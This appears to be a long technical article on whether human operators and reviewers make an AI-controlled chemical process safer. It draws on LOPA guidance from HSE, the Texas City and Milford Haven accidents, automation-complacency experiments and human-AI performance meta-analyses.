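Adopting a practice requires a formal hazard review, which process engineers call management of change. BP's policy required such a review before anyone revised a start-up procedure, but managers let operators alter steps or mark them "not applicable" without one. The approved rule must also keep all the conditions of the practice, including that the stirrer is labouring.

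Removing the steam bursts from the training data stops the AI from copying them directly, but doesn't teach it that they are dangerous or what to do when the valve sticks. The plant still needs a limit on sudden valve movements and a rule that the operator takes over the tank when the valve stops responding.

### Finding workarounds that nobody has reported

Engineers can begin by comparing the log with the written procedure, one step at a time. At Texas City, counting how often the level exceeded the instrument's range would have exposed the overfilling years before the explosion. Long periods in manual control, alarms that stay active for hours, and large differences between shifts are also good clues to a workaround. If the night crew switches the tank's steam valve to manual 30 times a month and the day crew does so twice, engineers can ask both crews why.

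A wrong sensor is harder to find because its readings agree with the controller's setpoint. Engineers can check it against a measurement that doesn't depend on the same probe, such as steam use. If the feed enters at 20 °C, heating it to 83 °C takes about 5% more steam than heating it to 80 °C (63 degrees of warming instead of 60, ignoring heat losses). If the probe reads 83 °C but the steam use over many batches fits 80 °C, the probe or the steam meter is probably wrong. Engineers can also check whether the operators' usual setpoint changes just after a calibration.

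Bridged guard switches can leave a similar contradiction. If a machine had 50 tool changes in a week, each of which requires opening the guard, but the log shows only two openings, somebody has probably bypassed the switch.

None of these checks shows why operators follow a practice, and some workarounds leave no trace in the control system. Engineers therefore need to show operators the unusual records and ask about them. They should also ask about some batches that went wrong when people followed the procedure, since looking only for deviations would miss a bad procedure.

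### Why punishing disclosure removes the data

The intensive-care nurses gave the researchers an explanation that wasn't in any of the logs. The researchers then thought of a system in which a nurse would record an unprescribed drug and a doctor would immediately review it. But the nurses said this couldn't go into the design because managers would "double down and exclude it" if they learned of the practice.

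At Texas City, some employees feared retaliation for reporting safety problems. EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* reports that after the explosion, BP announced disciplinary action against supervisors and hourly workers responsible for running the unit and acknowledged firing several employees. Whether or not those individuals were at fault, people at other plants could easily conclude that admitting to a common practice would endanger their careers.

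Punishment adds a strong reason to those operators already have for keeping their knowledge to themselves, and it may not stop the workarounds. In the 2006 survey, respondents thought that people could quickly reverse about 90% of the bypasses, so an operator who expects punishment can restore the guard before an inspection and bridge it again afterwards. The researchers promised anonymity and avoided collecting details that could identify a company. At the tank, if the first operator to explain the 83 °C setpoint gets a warning, the others will probably say nothing about the steam valve. The engineers then won't learn why they should exclude the steam bursts from the training data, and the bursts will stay in.

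The link between tolerance and accidents is a good argument against letting workarounds continue, and almost half of the respondents to the newer German survey wanted managers to respond more firmly to bypassing. A plant can protect the person who reports a practice and still stop the practice the same day if the hazard review shows it is too dangerous. Discipline is easier to justify once people have a workable alternative. For example, until someone recalibrates the probe, an order to hold 80 °C would only produce thick batches.

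## How much protection a human response gives

Safety engineers at chemical plants were counting people as safeguards decades before plants used AI to control equipment. Their usual method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). An analyst picks an event that could start an accident, such as a failed controller, estimates how often it happens, and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each protection layer fails. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop the accident independently of the others. An operator who responds to an alarm can count as a protection layer, but only under conditions that a person watching an AI often doesn't meet.

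### What makes an operator a protection layer

In 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot north of London, and the vapour exploded. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, worked with companies and trade unions on guidance to prevent a repeat. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) describes an alarm as only part of a protection layer, which also needs a sensor, a person and a device, such as a valve, that makes the process safe.

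Suppose the heated tank has a high-temperature alarm at 90 °C. The operator's response would qualify if:

- the alarm has high priority and she can pick it out from everything else on her screens
- written instructions give one clear action, such as closing a hand-operated steam valve
- she has enough time to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and act
- she has practised the response, and somebody is always there to make it
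- the sensor, the valve and the operator herself had no part in the fault that started the trouble.

The time requirement is easy to check. In one of HSE's examples, a storage tank fills at 1,200 cubic metres an hour, and stopping the flow takes five minutes after the alarm sounds. In that time, another 100 cubic metres raise the level by 0.2 metres, so the alarm has to sound when the level is still at least 0.2 metres below the automatic cut-off. HSE warns that analysts tend to find the right response obvious and allow too little time. They should allow enough time for a new operator, or an experienced one who has never seen this alarm.

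At the heated tank, the alarm sounds only five degrees below the interlock's threshold. The operator has ten minutes to respond if the liquid warms by half a degree a minute, but only 50 seconds if it warms by six degrees a minute, which is hardly enough to read the alarm and reach a valve. The operator's response can therefore count as protection against a fault that heats the tank slowly, but not against one that heats it quickly.

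Fuel depots have software that reminds operators when a transfer is nearly finished, but HSE gives it no credit as a separate layer of protection because it depends on the same operator to act. HSE also warns that operators may come to rely on the reminder to know when to act. An AI that tells the operator the tank is approaching a limit has both problems.

### Where the figure of 0.1 comes from

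In separate guidance on control systems, HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action once in ten demands, a probability of failure on demand of 0.1. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and regular checks that these still work, the figure may fall to 0.01 at best.

Few plants can claim that an alarm and its operator reduce risk more than tenfold. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, any company that makes this claim has to treat the alarm and operator together as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an interlock, and formally assess the person as well as the equipment.

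The 0.1 probability of failure is a planning convention, not a measurement of a particular tank's operator, but it is plausible. HSE divides the operator's response into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting. If each step fails independently one time in 40, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.975⁴, or just under 0.1, before counting a faulty sensor or a stuck valve. In worse conditions, 0.1 is too low. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for checking whether a plant can justify assuming even this much protection, given how long the operator needs to decide and act.

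A human response can be worth having even if it fails one time in ten. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) points out that an operator can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown, which a simple automatic trip can't do. This has some safety value too, because every shutdown leads to a start-up, and start-ups can be dangerous, as at Texas City.

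### Multiplying the layers

Suppose a sealed version of the tank has a relief valve, which opens if the pressure gets too high, but no interlock. A control failure overheats the tank 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the relief valve fails one time in a hundred. The accident rate is then

0.1 events a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

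or one in 10,000 years. The 0.1 events a year is close to the best an analyst may assume for an ordinary control system, because HSE's limit of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours works out at 0.09 a year.

Now suppose the event is a failure of the temperature probe, which has stuck at 80 °C, and the alarm uses the same probe. The controller keeps adding steam and the alarm stays silent. The operator may be alert and well trained, but she has nothing to respond to, so her probability of failure is 1:

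0.1 events a year × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year

The accident rate is ten times higher, even though nobody has become less competent. HSE doesn't allow an analyst to credit an alarm from the gauge whose failure started the event, or a response that uses the failed valve.

Most plants have a mixture of causes. If 40% of the events start with the probe, the rate is 0.04 × 1 × 0.01 + 0.06 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00046 accidents a year, and the probe accounts for 87% of them. A second probe for the alarm would prevent far more accidents than further operator training.

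### Shared causes between the person and the AI

An AI and its operator usually rely on the same instruments. If a temperature probe reads too low, the AI proposes more heat, and the operator sees a low reading that seems to justify it. Her approval adds little protection unless she has other evidence, such as a second thermometer or the smell of burning product.

An operator's response to an alarm may depend on her own earlier decision. Suppose a plant assumes a 0.1 probability that she fails to reject a dangerous setpoint and a 0.1 probability that she fails to respond to the later alarm, and claims a combined failure probability of 0.01. If she approved the setpoint because she misunderstood the batch, she may well misread the alarm too. If she has a 50% chance of failing the second time after failing the first, the combined probability is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, five times the claimed figure.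 HSE similarly notes that if an operator filling a tank has failed to stop the flow at the right level, the analyst may not be able to count the same operator's response to the next alarm as protection.

How much protection a second person adds depends on how likely they are to make the same error as the first, and HSE grades checks on this basis. The grades range from checks where the second person has no reason to notice what the first missed to checks that are done separately and designed to reveal mistakes. HSE gives no standard probabilities for the grades and advises analysts who are in doubt to claim no benefit from the check. It also notes that people may take less care when they know somebody will check their work. An AI whose proposals always go to a person won't become careless in this way, but the engineers who set its limits might.

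In a set of slides, HSE's laboratory (HSL, 2016) objects more generally that operators both control and protect the process, so it is hard to show that a person's failure as a safeguard is independent of the control failure that created the danger. For related reasons, HSL doesn't consider LOPA well suited to complex systems. These objections support using LOPA to find shared parts, but suggest that it won't give a precise accident rate.

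### Estimating the chance of human error

Human reliability analysis (HRA) replaces the standard 0.1 with an estimate for a particular task. In many versions, the analyst starts with a basic error probability for that type of task and multiplies it by factors for the conditions. Suppose operators misdiagnose a familiar fault one time in 100. Barely enough time might multiply this by ten, and high stress might double it:

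0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2

These invented numbers show how quickly poor conditions can use up the usual allowance. The complexity of the task also matters. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) relates it to the number of similar switches or valves a person could confuse, the other jobs in progress, the number of people involved, and any judgement or calculation. Most steps in chemical plants are simple, but an operator responding to an alarm almost always has something else to do at the same time.

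In other methods, analysts list the ways a crew could go wrong in a specific situation, then experts estimate how likely each one is. This explains the possible failures better, but it is harder to trace how the experts arrived at their numbers.

Organisations from ten countries tested both kinds of method for *The International HRA Empirical Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2014. Fourteen crews from a nuclear power plant dealt with emergencies in a full-scale simulator at Halden, Norway. Each emergency had a basic version and a harder one. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular tasks, and the staff who scored the crews didn't know the predictions.

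| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Find and isolate a leaking steam generator in time | 1 of 14 |
| The same, with a broken steam line and no radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators boil dry | 0 of 10 |
| The same, with two of three level readings faulty | 7 of 10 |
| Notice a leaking relief valve within five minutes | 7 of 7 |

Of the evidence here, the cooling task comes closest to measuring how a shared sensor affects people. The crews in the harder version had enough time if they recognised when to start. But the faulty readings hid the condition that should have prompted them, and they were absorbed in following the procedure. Good training and a written response, two of HSE's requirements, didn't make up for bad instruments.

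The predictions were least reliable for the tasks that mattered most, and many methods gave failure probabilities that were too low for the hardest ones. One team estimated a 2.5% chance that a crew would miss the leaking relief valve, but all seven crews missed it. The team had assumed that crews would diagnose the situation correctly once they were in the right procedure. The methods also gave widely different probabilities for the same task. None was consistently cautious, so a plant can't get a safe estimate just by choosing a supposedly conservative method.

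Every crew that started emergency cooling too late to keep the steam generators from boiling dry still started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most teams making predictions had expected a crew that missed the first deadline to be likely to miss the second. New information seems to have helped the crews recover. One mistake therefore doesn't always lead to another, though it is still risky to treat repeated human failures as independent.

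NRC concludes that human reliability analysis can predict how crews perform but needs important improvements. The simulator results can't confirm that 0.1 is the right failure rate for a good alarm, because even a task with no failures in ten attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%. The researchers also made the scenarios deliberately difficult, in part by setting some of the time limits to make them harder. The failure rates of 50% to 100% are therefore a warning about missing or misleading information and short deadlines, not an estimate of how often operators would fail on an ordinary night at a tank.

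### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disturbed several processes. The control system showed one valve as open when it was shut, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel it couldn't leave. About five hours after the lightning, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

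In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at Milford Haven, two of the operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, a rate above what an operator can manage. The rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times that. Even if the two operators had divided the alarms perfectly and spent only ten seconds on each, they would have needed 23 minutes to get through them.

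A layer of protection analysis (LOPA) can easily miss failures that share a cause. An analyst who studies one alarm at a time may find that each has a clear response and a trained operator, and assign each a failure probability of 0.1. But one disturbance can set off hundreds of alarms at once, and the operator then fails to respond to most of them because there are too many. The disturbance creates the danger and also prevents the operator from stopping it, much as a failed probe disables its own alarm.

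The explosion led HSE to produce guidance on alarms, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. HSE advises in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. Its technical guidance suggests grouping related alarms and suppressing less important ones, for instance hiding the "high" alarm once the "very high" alarm for the same reading goes off. Suppression is also risky, because someone has to make sure hidden alarms come back when they matter.

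During a flood of alarms, an AI could help by picking out the few that need action. It could also make the flood worse by adding its own warnings, which unusual readings are likely to trigger at the same time as the ordinary alarms.

### When a reviewer reduces harm

The 0.1 convention suits safeguards that people rarely need. The heated tank's AI proposes a setpoint every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year. If one in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer misses one in ten of those, about five harmful setpoints a year get through. LOPA also counts a failed response as no response, but a reviewer can turn a good proposal into a bad one.

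Let p be the chance that an AI action is harmful, d the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful action, and g the chance that she turns a sound action into a harmful one.

1. Without a reviewer, the chance of harm per action is p.
2. With a reviewer, harmful actions still get through with probability p(1 − d).
3. She also creates new harm with probability (1 − p)g.
4. The total with a reviewer is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)g, which is lower than p only if pd > (1 − p)g.

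The reviewer has to prevent more harm than she causes. This illustration uses invented numbers and counts 10,000 proposals. In the first case, p = 0.01, d = 0.5 and g = 0.002. In the second, the AI is better, so p is ten times lower (0.001), the reviewer catches less (d = 0.2), and g is unchanged.

| Per 10,000 proposals | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals from the AI | 100 | 10 |
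| Harmful proposals she stops | 50 | 2 |
| Harmful proposals she misses | 50 | 8 |
| Sound proposals she makes harmful | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful actions with a reviewer | 70 | 28 |

The reviewer reduces the chance of harm from 0.01 to about 0.007 in the first case, but raises it from 0.001 to about 0.0028 in the second. The better AI is still safer than the worse one when both have a reviewer, but it would be even safer without her.

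Better vigilance alone wouldn't make the second arrangement safer than having no operator, because even if she stopped all ten harmful proposals, she would still create 20 harmful actions. The plant would have to reduce g, for example by letting her reject a setpoint but not type in her own. If that cut g to 0.0001, she would create one harmful action in 10,000 and stop two, so the total would fall from ten to nine. A rejection can still do harm, since the old setpoint may be wrong for the next batch.

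Automation complacency will probably lower d as the AI improves, though experiments are needed to measure by how much. A plant may also have no good estimate of g, because its records will show that the operator changed a setpoint but not what would have happened if she had left it alone.

### Severity and the reviewer's own safety

Counting harmful actions treats a spoiled batch and a fire as equals. To allow for severity, let H be the average damage from the harmful actions she stops and G the average damage from those she creates. She then helps if

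pdH > (1 − p)gG

In the second case, she stops two harmful actions for every 20 she causes, so she is worth having only if the actions she stops are, on average, more than ten times as harmful as the ones she causes. That could easily be true if the AI's rare mistakes start fires and hers spoil batches. It would be false if she notices the slow, minor problems and misses the fast, serious ones.

An interlock mainly changes the size of the effect, not its direction. If it independently stops 99 out of 100 harmful actions, whoever caused them, the second case has 0.28 accidents per 10,000 proposals with a reviewer and 0.1 without, so the reviewer still makes things worse, but by much less. The balance can shift in her favour for hazards the interlock doesn't cover, such as a thick batch burning onto the coil at 86 °C, because she may be the only safeguard. It shifts against her if she can bypass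 the interlock.

The calculation should also include the reviewer's own safety. She risks little in a distant control room, but if she has to check each proposal at the tank, she is beside it for all 28 harmful actions in the second case. Without a reviewer, there would be ten harmful actions, possibly with nobody nearby. HSE raises the same problem with fuel leaks. When a site's procedures send operators to investigate a suspected leak, more people may be close to the vapour cloud if it ignites, so an estimate based on the average number of people in the area will understate the casualties.

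## Experiments on people supervising automation

A reviewer makes an AI safer only if she prevents more harm than she causes, and automation may gradually make her worse at preventing it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument for this, mainly about process plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to monitor a machine that usually works and take over when it doesn't. By then something is probably wrong with the process, so she needs more skill than usual, but she no longer gets the everyday practice that kept her skilled.

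Before the AI arrived, the heated tank's operators might have chosen a setpoint every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year. If five operators shared the work equally, each made about 10,500 decisions a year. If the AI now hands control back to them twice a year, for an hour each time, the whole group makes only 12 decisions a year, all in abnormal conditions, and at least three of the five operators get no practice that year.

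Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. If so, how well people take over from an AI in its first few years at a plant is a poor guide to how well they will do so in its tenth year.

She thought monitoring had its own problems. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault. If scale builds up on the tank's heating coil, the controller opens the steam valve further to hold 80 °C. The temperature reading looks normal for weeks, until the valve is fully open and the tank starts to cool.

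### Complacency, lost awareness and lost skill

Suppose the AI wrongly leaves the setpoint at 80 °C while a batch thickens. A complacent operator doesn't check the tank. A second operator checks it but takes the batch for an ordinary one because she has lost situation awareness, meaning an up-to-date understanding of what the process is doing and where it is heading. A third recognises the thick batch but raises the setpoint too far because her skills have decayed. Training in how to handle thick batches won't help an operator who doesn't check the tank.

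Some direct evidence suggests that people check less when more is automated. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson found that railway signallers sat back while watching their screens for an average of 22 seconds per 15-minute period when they set every train's route by hand, and 365 seconds when a computer set most of the routes. The signallers may not have missed anything while sitting back, but Balfe and colleagues also cite an experiment by Röttger, Bali and Manzey (2009) in which people looked up information less often when they had more automated support.

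Checking a reliable machine less often can be sensible, but it becomes complacency when the operator checks less than the machine's real error rate justifies. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, concludes that drivers who do other tasks while using automation are less aware of their situation than when driving manually. The tank's operator always has other tasks, because she looks after thirty other pieces of equipment. Rebuilding awareness also takes time. According to Bainbridge, operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to a problem may have only two minutes before the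 interlock trips.

The evidence on skill is less direct. Bainbridge describes studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. She argues that an experienced operator who only watches will come to perform like an inexperienced one. The studies show how control would worsen if an operator lost skill, but they compare different people and don't measure how quickly one person's skill fades.

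### More automation and harder failures

If automation makes takeovers worse, more automation should make them worse still. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They compare systems by their degree of automation, which is how much of the sensing, analysis, choice and action the machine does instead of the person. At the tank, a simple system might only warn that the stirrer's motor is drawing more current. A more automated one would also diagnose a thick batch, the next would propose 83 °C, and the most automated would set 83 °C by itself.

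Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise the main evidence, which is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. Few of the original papers had reported the size of their effects, so the team could only rank the conditions within each study. They then calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. Without ties, the formula is

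τ = (pairs in which more automation scored higher − pairs in which it scored lower) ÷ all pairs

Three degrees of automation give three pairs. If more automation scored lower in two pairs and higher in one, τ = (1 − 2) ÷ 3 = −0.33. The averages were as follows:

| What the researchers measured | Studies | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
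| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to help in ordinary conditions and to hurt after a failure. The evidence is strongest for routine performance, which improved in 12 of 16 studies. Five of the nine studies of failures found worse performance with more automation. The result for awareness was barely significant, and people became more aware in two of the 11 studies that measured it. The result for workload fell just short of significance.

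The harm seemed greatest when the machine chose the action instead of only analysing information. In the studies that compared these two kinds of system, τ for performance after a failure averaged −0.90. This would suggest letting the AI diagnose the thick batch while the operator chooses the setpoint. However, only two of the six studies measured performance after a failure, and the same three researchers ran both.

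The meta-analysis also doesn't measure how much worse people became. A τ of −0.34 could represent a delay of seconds or a missed emergency, so an engineer can't use it to estimate how many harmful setpoints a reviewer will catch. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 studies, so it's uncertain how far the results apply to experienced operators.

### The dispute over nuclear crews

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the lumberjack effect among professionals. Eight licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant used a computerised aid to carry out test procedures on the pressure-relief system. The crews worked without automation and with three increasing degrees of it, and in each scenario a valve failed to close.

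More automation didn't reliably worsen the crews' handling of the stuck valve or change their workload. Their measured situation awareness rose, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts a fall. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- The valve failed, but the aid kept working. The lumberjack effect is about failures of the automation itself.
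- The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The awareness questionnaire asked which readings were important, not what they were. At the tank, an operator may know that the motor current matters without knowing that it is rising.
- The crews themselves reported more trouble staying in the loop with higher automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.

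The small sample is a serious problem. If automation tripled the chance of mishandling the valve, from 10% to 30%, about one of eight crews would mishandle it without automation and about two with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The scenarios also resembled each other, so after the first stuck valve the crews probably expected another, whereas the tank's operator may wait years between failures.

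The objection about the valve is a less convincing reason to dismiss the study. Operators need to notice a stuck valve even when the AI works perfectly, and the study is some evidence that they still can when procedures are automated. It provides much less evidence about what happens when the AI itself proposes the wrong step.

Jamieson and Skraaning had other reasons for doubt. Their slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, which predate the 2019 paper, describe an experiment in another nuclear simulator. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance during failures. The slides describe the participants as mostly engineers working alone, although a table in them lists the participants as licensed operators.

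In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped only when something failed. The researchers identified 17 moments when the operators had probably lost track of the plant. Experts examined these cases, but the researchers did not find the decline in performance they had expected from so much automation. The experiment was exploratory, so it can't rule out an effect.

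The slides also list six studies in complex settings, including the two on procedures, and none found a reliable loss of awareness or performance after failure. Some of the other four were even smaller. A drone-routing experiment by Calhoun and colleagues had six participants, who were military personnel but new to the task.

A more basic difficulty is deciding how automated a real job is. Jamieson and Skraaning revisited six realistic scenarios that experts had sorted by level of automation, and tried to reproduce the sorting from records of what the automatic devices did. They found that almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula. Similarly, the tank is almost completely automated if you count valve movements, but it may not be automated at all if you count setpoint decisions. In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex systems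 differ in kind, so data from one can't reliably predict performance in the other.

Much of the later debate concerns what counts as a failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson use three aviation incidents to argue against a narrow definition. If the tank's probe reads low, for example, the AI will work as designed and still overheat the liquid. We would learn little about how operators handle this from an experiment in which the AI simply switches itself off. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) emphasizes what the display shows people about the automation's state, whether it has failed or is working as designed. This focus seems more useful for an operator, who has to act before anyone has classified the fault.

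Laboratory experiments show a clear trade-off on average, but the nuclear experiments leave the size of the effect in a working control room unknown. Some researchers still present the trade-off as settled. Johnson (2025), for instance, writes in a paper on industrial systems that earlier research "shows clear trade-offs".

### Six railway signallers

Balfe and colleagues tested six railway signallers on a training simulator of the equipment they used every day. All six had worked at the same large London signal box for at least five years. They set routes by hand, used preset paths that repeated automatically, or supervised a computer that followed the timetable and settled conflicts between trains. Halfway through each half-hour session, the researchers closed a busy station platform, and the signallers had to send trains around it.

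| | By hand | Preset paths | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score against the timetable | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Workload before the closure (1–9) | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Workload after the closure (1–9) | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

Automation helped, and the preset paths provided most of the benefit. Scores with preset paths and with the computer didn't differ reliably. Workload rose most sharply for signallers using the computer, who suddenly had to get involved, but it stayed lower than with the other methods.

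The closed platform was a good test of an unusual situation, because signallers couldn't rely on the computer to route trains correctly during the disruption. But each signaller received only one score for the whole half hour. They could therefore have handled the closure worse with the computer and still scored well overall because of the quiet first half.

The score also measured punctuality, not safety. In all three conditions, interlocking prevented signallers from sending two trains into the same section of track. Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness because they had no validated way to measure it for signallers. Their results support automating routine control where an interlock protects against the main hazard, but don't show that the signallers were an effective safeguard.

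### Are people and AI better together?

The experiments described so far compare people using different amounts of automation. A plant deciding whether to keep a human reviewer also needs to know how the AI performs alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023.

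Vaccaro and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which measures them in standard deviations. If a task's scores have a standard deviation of ten points, g = −0.23 means the combination scored about 2.3 points lower.

| Comparison | g | What it could tell a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | Whether to give operators AI advice |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | Whether to combine them at all |
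| The same, where people were better | +0.46 | Whether advice helps the stronger operator |
| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 | Whether to let a person overrule the stronger AI |

These results are compatible. Where the AI was better than people alone, people with AI help beat people alone by 0.74 but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. A company that compared its assisted operators only with its unassisted ones would report a clear success and miss that the AI did better by itself.

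Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. One set of experiments compared different tasks using the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. This was worse than the AI alone, so people must have changed more of its right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

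The −0.54 is the most worrying figure for a reviewer at a plant, because it suggests that someone who is worse than the AI overall will often fail the break-even condition, making bad overrides that outweigh the good ones. Performance fell for a different reason in an experiment by Ephrath (1980), which Bainbridge cites. Operators made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their work.

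But these scores measure accuracy, error or quality, not safety. An accuracy score, for example, ignores how severe each mistake is. The AI in the bird and hotel experiments was also wrong 27% of the time, so people had frequent reminders to check it. An operator whose AI makes one harmful proposal in 1,000 gets far fewer reminders.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The averages therefore apply to people in the loop and are weak evidence about an operator on the loop, who has to notice that a system is already doing the wrong thing. Typical tasks included classifying images and predicting house prices, which involve no steam, moving machinery or interlocks.

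The AI systems are also several generations old. If the pattern holds for newer ones, then as AI improves, people will make the result worse on more of the tasks where they used to improve it. This is an extrapolation, since people might also learn to work better with newer systems. Even among the old experiments, the results varied greatly and very little of the variation was due to chance, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular plant.

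The result depended on the type of task. When people chose among fixed options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as text or an image, the estimate was positive (+0.19) but not significantly different from zero. Accepting or rejecting a setpoint is a choice among fixed options. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence, which many designers hope will help them catch errors, made no significant difference on average.

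Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22) but far too uncertain to establish a benefit. Dividing the work may still be better than having both the person and the AI do all of it. For example, the tank's operator could use the sound, which the AI can't detect, to decide whether a batch is thick, and the AI could then calculate the setpoint.

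### When people can learn from the results

Operators work with the same equipment for years, but most participants in these experiments had little time to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

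Berger and colleagues again compared each human-AI combination with the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination tended to do worse without feedback (g = −0.17) and slightly better with it (g = +0.12). The difference was larger when people also saw explanations of the AI's answers (g = −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it). Explanations may help people only once they can learn how often explanations accompany wrong answers.

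This result is encouraging but tentative, because the range of plausible values for the +0.30 includes zero and the estimate comes from only 24 effect sizes. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or better designs. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that vary feedback directly. They also cite Rieger and colleagues (2025), who found that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance in a task where people control a changing process, which is closer to running a plant than labelling pictures is.

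Feedback at a plant is often slow or missing. If the operator accepts the AI's proposal of 83 °C, a laboratory may not test the batch until hours later, after her shift has ended. If she rejects a proposal of 86 °C, she never finds out whether it would have burnt the batch. After 100 rejections she may feel experienced at catching the AI's mistakes, even if 90 of the rejected proposals were sound.

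## Accident and operating records with and without people

Accident records are a biased sample of what people do because they include failures that people caused or didn't stop, but very few that people prevented. A plant might still prefer to learn from real accidents, since experiments on supervision last hours or days and rarely put anyone in danger.

Suppose the heated tank's AI proposes 86 °C for a thick batch 20 times in a year, and each batch would burn onto the coil at that temperature. The operator refuses 19 of these proposals but accepts one on a busy night, so one batch burns instead of 20. The plant's only accident report cites operator error, and anyone who reads only accident reports may wrongly conclude that the tank would be safer without her.

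*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) compares this bias with a problem from the Second World War. Allied engineers plotted the bullet holes on aircraft that had returned and planned to add armour where the holes clustered. Abraham Wald, who oversaw the work, realised that aircraft hit in the other places hadn't come back, so those places needed the armour. Aviation safety data has the opposite gap, because investigators study the few flights that went wrong and hardly ever the ones on which a crew stopped something from going wrong.

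The gap can affect decisions about automation. Holbrook and colleagues, working for NASA, cite a 2016 plan for air taxis in which Uber named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and wanted full autonomy as quickly as possible. Uber may be right, but a count of pilots' errors can't establish that without a count of the accidents they prevented.

### How often pilots step in

Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, attempts a rough count, which he calls a thought experiment:

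1. From 2007 to 2016, jets worldwide made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents.
2. Earlier research implicated human error in 70% to 80% of aviation accidents. The higher figure gives about 310 accidents.
3. Pilots manage a malfunction on 20% of normal flights, which gives about 48.8 million flights.
4. Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives about 157,000 flights with a managed malfunction for every accident involving human error.

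ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), written by a NASA team for a pilots' union magazine, turns this into a claim that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for each such accident. (The union is campaigning against plans to reduce the number of pilots in the cockpit.)

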